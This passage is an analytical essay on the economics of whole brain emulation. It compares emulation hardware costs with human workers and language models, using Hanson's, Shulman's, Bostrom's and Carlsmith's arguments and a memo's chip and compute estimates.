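Hanson hasn't abandoned the scenario. When GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. In 2026 he gave a talk called *The Age of EM* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

### What a copy of a brain inherits

Even if brain emulations came first, other designs might later displace them. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, lists emulation among several plausible routes to superintelligence. But a faithful emulation at normal speed is only as clever as the person it copies, so to reach superintelligence someone would have to speed it up, organise many copies of it or alter it.

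The brain had to grow from an embryo, fit through a birth canal and run on food. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that a neuron can fire only about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, and that nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second at most. An engineer designing a mind for chips doesn't face those limits. An emulation would run on the same chips, but would have to use most of their computing power to simulate cells.

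An emulation also loses the brain's energy efficiency. The 2026 memo on brain emulation gives a central estimate of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for one emulation. At 700 watts each, they would draw 14 megawatts, about 700,000 times the brain's 20 watts.

An owner who wanted to save money would start by removing the parts of the brain that an emulation doesn't need for its work. An emulated accountant, for example, doesn't need to control a stomach or balance on legs. The cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one have walked, talked and lived fairly normal lives. Removing it would save less than its share of neurons suggests, because synapses take up nearly all of an emulation's memory and the cerebellum probably has only a small share of them. To save much, the owner would have to remove parts of the cortex,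 where Hanson's point about dense connections is strongest.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a more gradual process, in which emulations could turn into another design one part at a time. An emulation might hand its arithmetic to an ordinary program, then its memory for facts, then its planning, each time because the replacement was cheaper. The human mind's particular combination of abilities may be efficient only for something built out of neurons. If so, Bostrom warns, the economy might end up with extraordinarily complex and productive systems, none of which is conscious.

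### Competition between copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how people could improve emulations without understanding them. They could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best performers as the starting point for the next round, and delete the rest. They could also change the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expects most of these changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive, and a company would need only one success because it could copy the result. This trial-and-error approach is a good answer to Hanson's claim that a poorly understood brain can't be usefully reorganised, since farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

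The simplest improvement leaves the brain unchanged. A company could save an emulated worker's state when she is rested and interested in her work, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this could make emulations several times more productive, because people spend much of their lives tired, bored, distracted or asleep.

Deleting copies of an emulation works best if the copies don't mind. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. An emulation who thought this way might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman expects competition to favour groups of related copies who are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, which he calls superorganisms.

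When emulations earn only enough to keep running, a small advantage is enough to replace a whole population. Suppose hardware rents for $10 an hour and an ordinary emulation earns exactly that. A superorganism whose members produce 5% more can pay $10.50. Its owners make more copies, the rent rises to $10.50, and the ordinary emulation can no longer afford to run.

Shulman argues that this pressure could also force competitors to adopt changes nobody wanted, such as one that made emulations more productive but slightly more likely to go insane or change their values. After enough rounds of such changes, the population might contain nothing that earlier humans or emulations would have valued. He cites a 2004 paper in which Bostrom warned that competition among emulations could remove happiness, humour and conscious experience.

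A government could forbid all this, but it would have to compete with governments that hadn't. If two economies start at the same size, and one doubles every month while the other, with stricter laws, doubles every two months, the first will be 64 times as large after a year. Shulman thinks only some form of global government could reliably hold back such pressures, and that superorganisms might make one easier to set up, because identical copies with stable values could staff its police and inspectorate. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, agrees that emulation is "not a stable resting point". In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treats Shulman's paper as another argument for the Singularity Institute's belief that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

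Competition in real markets is less severe than in these examples, and buyers often stay with a supplier who charges 5% more than its competitors. How quickly emulations would lose work to other designs therefore depends on how much cheaper those designs are.

### What one emulation would cost

The memo puts the cost of renting an H100 at about $2 an hour, so its central estimate is

20,000 chips × $2 = $40,000 an hour.

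The memo compares a brain emulation with a skilled worker who costs $200 an hour. At human speed, the emulation does an hour's work for $40,000, or 200 times the worker's price. At five times human speed, the memo's upper limit, it does five hours' work for the same money, so each hour of work costs $8,000, or 40 times the worker's price.

The number of chips depends mainly on memory, because the emulation has to keep the state of every synapse available even when nothing is happening there. Here the memo's main text doesn't quite add up. It gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips but says that the synapses take up 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so that much data would need

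3 petabytes / 80 gigabytes = 37,500 chips, or 5 petabytes / 80 gigabytes = 62,500 chips.

| Data to hold | Chips | Cost per hour | Compared with the worker, at human speed | At five times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 petabytes (central estimate) | 20,000 | $40,000 | 200 times | 40 times |
| 3 petabytes | 37,500 | $75,000 | 375 times | 75 times |
| 5 petabytes | 62,500 | $125,000 | 625 times | 125 times |

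The memo's appendix explains most of the difference. Its estimate of 20,000 chips assumes that developers store some numbers less precisely and delete many of the weakest synapses. It suggests they might delete between half and nine tenths of them, but says nobody has shown that this works in a detailed brain simulation. Newer chips hold 288 gigabytes each, so 10,000 to 17,000 of them could hold all 3 to 5 petabytes, though they cost more to rent.

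These figures also assume that the emulation works every hour it runs. A faithful copy would get tired, and if it slept for a third of the time, each hour of work would cost 50% more. Restarting it from a rested copy would avoid this, but it would forget whatever it had learned that day. Shulman's experiments would be prohibitively expensive at these prices. Giving 1,000 copies a single 40-hour week of training would cost between $320 million and $1.6 billion.

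The comparison with human workers is the most likely to change, because nobody will have an emulation to run for decades. The price of a given amount of computing has fallen about tenfold every eight years. If that continued, an emulation would become as cheap as the $200 worker in roughly 12 to 18 years, before Schons's optimistic date for the first one. Memory has been getting cheaper more slowly than arithmetic, so reaching that point might take longer. Hanson could still be right that emulations would undercut biological people soon after the first ones arrived.

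Cheaper chips wouldn't make emulations more competitive with other AI, which would run on the same chips. The memo estimates that a copy of a leading language model needs 8 to 16 H100s, so 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies instead of one emulated person. It also calculates that writing a 2,000-word document would cost 3 to 9 cents with a language model (about 3,000 tokens at $10 to $30 per million) and $160,000 with an emulation that took four hours at human speed. This understates the language model's cost, because current models often write many pages of hidden reasoning before they answer, but even 100 times as many tokens would cost at most $9.

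If brain emulations cost only 5% more than other designs, people could keep using them out of habit or loyalty. People still use wood alongside steel because wood is cheap and easy to saw, but they would have stopped using it at ten thousand times the price.

### How much of the brain's activity is useful?

Emulations need so much computing because they reproduce the brain's machinery in detail, and much of that detail may not matter for thinking. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to do the brain's tasks, whatever method a machine used. He consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing in basic arithmetic operations per second.

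The method he trusts most starts from the brain's signals. Take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which receives a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to handle each arrival, it needs between

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷

operations per second. He also looked at artificial systems that do what a known part of the brain does, such as the retina, and scaled them up. For an upper limit, he used the brain's energy supply and the least energy that physics allows for a computation. He concludes that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on any of this.

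The emulation described in the memo needs about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second even after every saving, which is 600 times Carlsmith's central figure. An H100 performs about 67 trillion of the relevant operations per second, so the hardware cost varies widely across Carlsmith's estimates.

| Operations per second | H100s needed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | A fraction of one | 30 cents |
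| 10¹⁵ | 15 | $30 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1,500 | $3,000 |
| 10²¹ | 15 million | $30 million |

A machine with a person's abilities would be cheaper than today's $200-an-hour worker if it cost $30 an hour, but 15 times as expensive if it cost $3,000 an hour.

The table is too optimistic about memory, which Carlsmith assumes isn't a constraint. Storing even one byte for each of 170 trillion synapses would take 170 terabytes, the memory of about 2,100 H100s, which would cost over $4,000 an hour. To get near $30, a design would have to do without most of the brain's synapses as well as most of its chemistry. Language models can do a great deal of intellectual work with far fewer adjustable numbers than the brain has synapses, although they still can't do everything a person can.

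If 10¹⁵ is about right, a faithful emulation spends nearly all its computing on details that don't contribute to the work, and anyone who finds out which details these are can do the same work with hundreds of times less computing. The case for displacement is then very strong. If the real requirement is closer to 10¹⁸, the emulation needs most of the computing it uses, and a trimmed version would have little advantage over a complete one. Designs unlike the brain could still displace it, though. Carlsmith points out that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way, so none of his methods gives the minimum computing required.

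A low figure could also help emulated people, if developers could compress them. Developers already train small networks to imitate large ones, and might do the same with an emulation. The memo's guess is that this could work for the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, with much less confidence about how the person's beliefs and memories would change over years. To collect examples of those changes, developers might have to run the full emulation through years of experience. Each year would cost between $70 million and $350 million at the memo's central price, and the developers would be putting a person through it to get training data.

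### Work that only a person can do

Some customers wouldn't want the cheapest AI that could do the work. A dying woman who pays for her own emulation wants to survive, and a more capable AI of another design wouldn't give her that. Her husband may also want her to survive. A publisher who wants another novel in her style probably doesn't need an emulation, because a language model trained on her books might satisfy readers for a few dollars. This market is therefore smaller than it first appears. It consists mainly of people who care whether the copy really is the person, and they would be paying more for that person to exist than for any work the emulation does.

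Hanson's retired ems run slowly to save money. Running slowly would save less if memory is the main expense, because a slow emulation has as many synapses to store as a fast one. It could keep most of its synapse data on cheaper storage and load it when needed. At ordinary cloud prices of about $20 per terabyte a month, storing 3 petabytes would cost $60,000 a month, which a rich family could afford now and many others could if prices kept falling.

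The memo considers several public uses for brain emulations and finds most of them weak. People might trust a government more if emulated humans supervised its AI systems, but biological humans with good software could do that for far less. Researchers might study an emulation as an example of human values, but they can already interview living people, and language models have learned a lot about human values from human writing.

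A worldwide ban on other advanced AI would change the competition more than anything else. Emulations would then compete only with biological people, and Hanson's account of copying and falling wages might apply once chips were cheap enough. Even before then, governments might pay for a few emulations to do urgent research, since an emulated scientist running at five times human speed could do five years' work in one.

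The memo puts the chance of a world in which such a ban holds and emulations are useful at about 1%. It also assumes that, even with help from AGI, people would need about a year to produce the first emulation, so the ban would have to last at least that long. Suppose it has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and work done beforehand brings the emulation forward by Δ months from month T. The chance that this makes the difference is approximately

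h × Δ × e^(−hT)

which is highest when h is 1/T. The memo estimates that $100 million spent now would save about 0.3 months. With T at 12, the chance is at most 0.9%, because a ban that is likely to collapse early collapses before the emulation is ready, and a stable one lasts long enough without the extra work.

A ban would also need a rule for how much of a brain an emulation has to keep, because every owner would have a reason to delete another few per cent of the synapses or replace another part with ordinary software.
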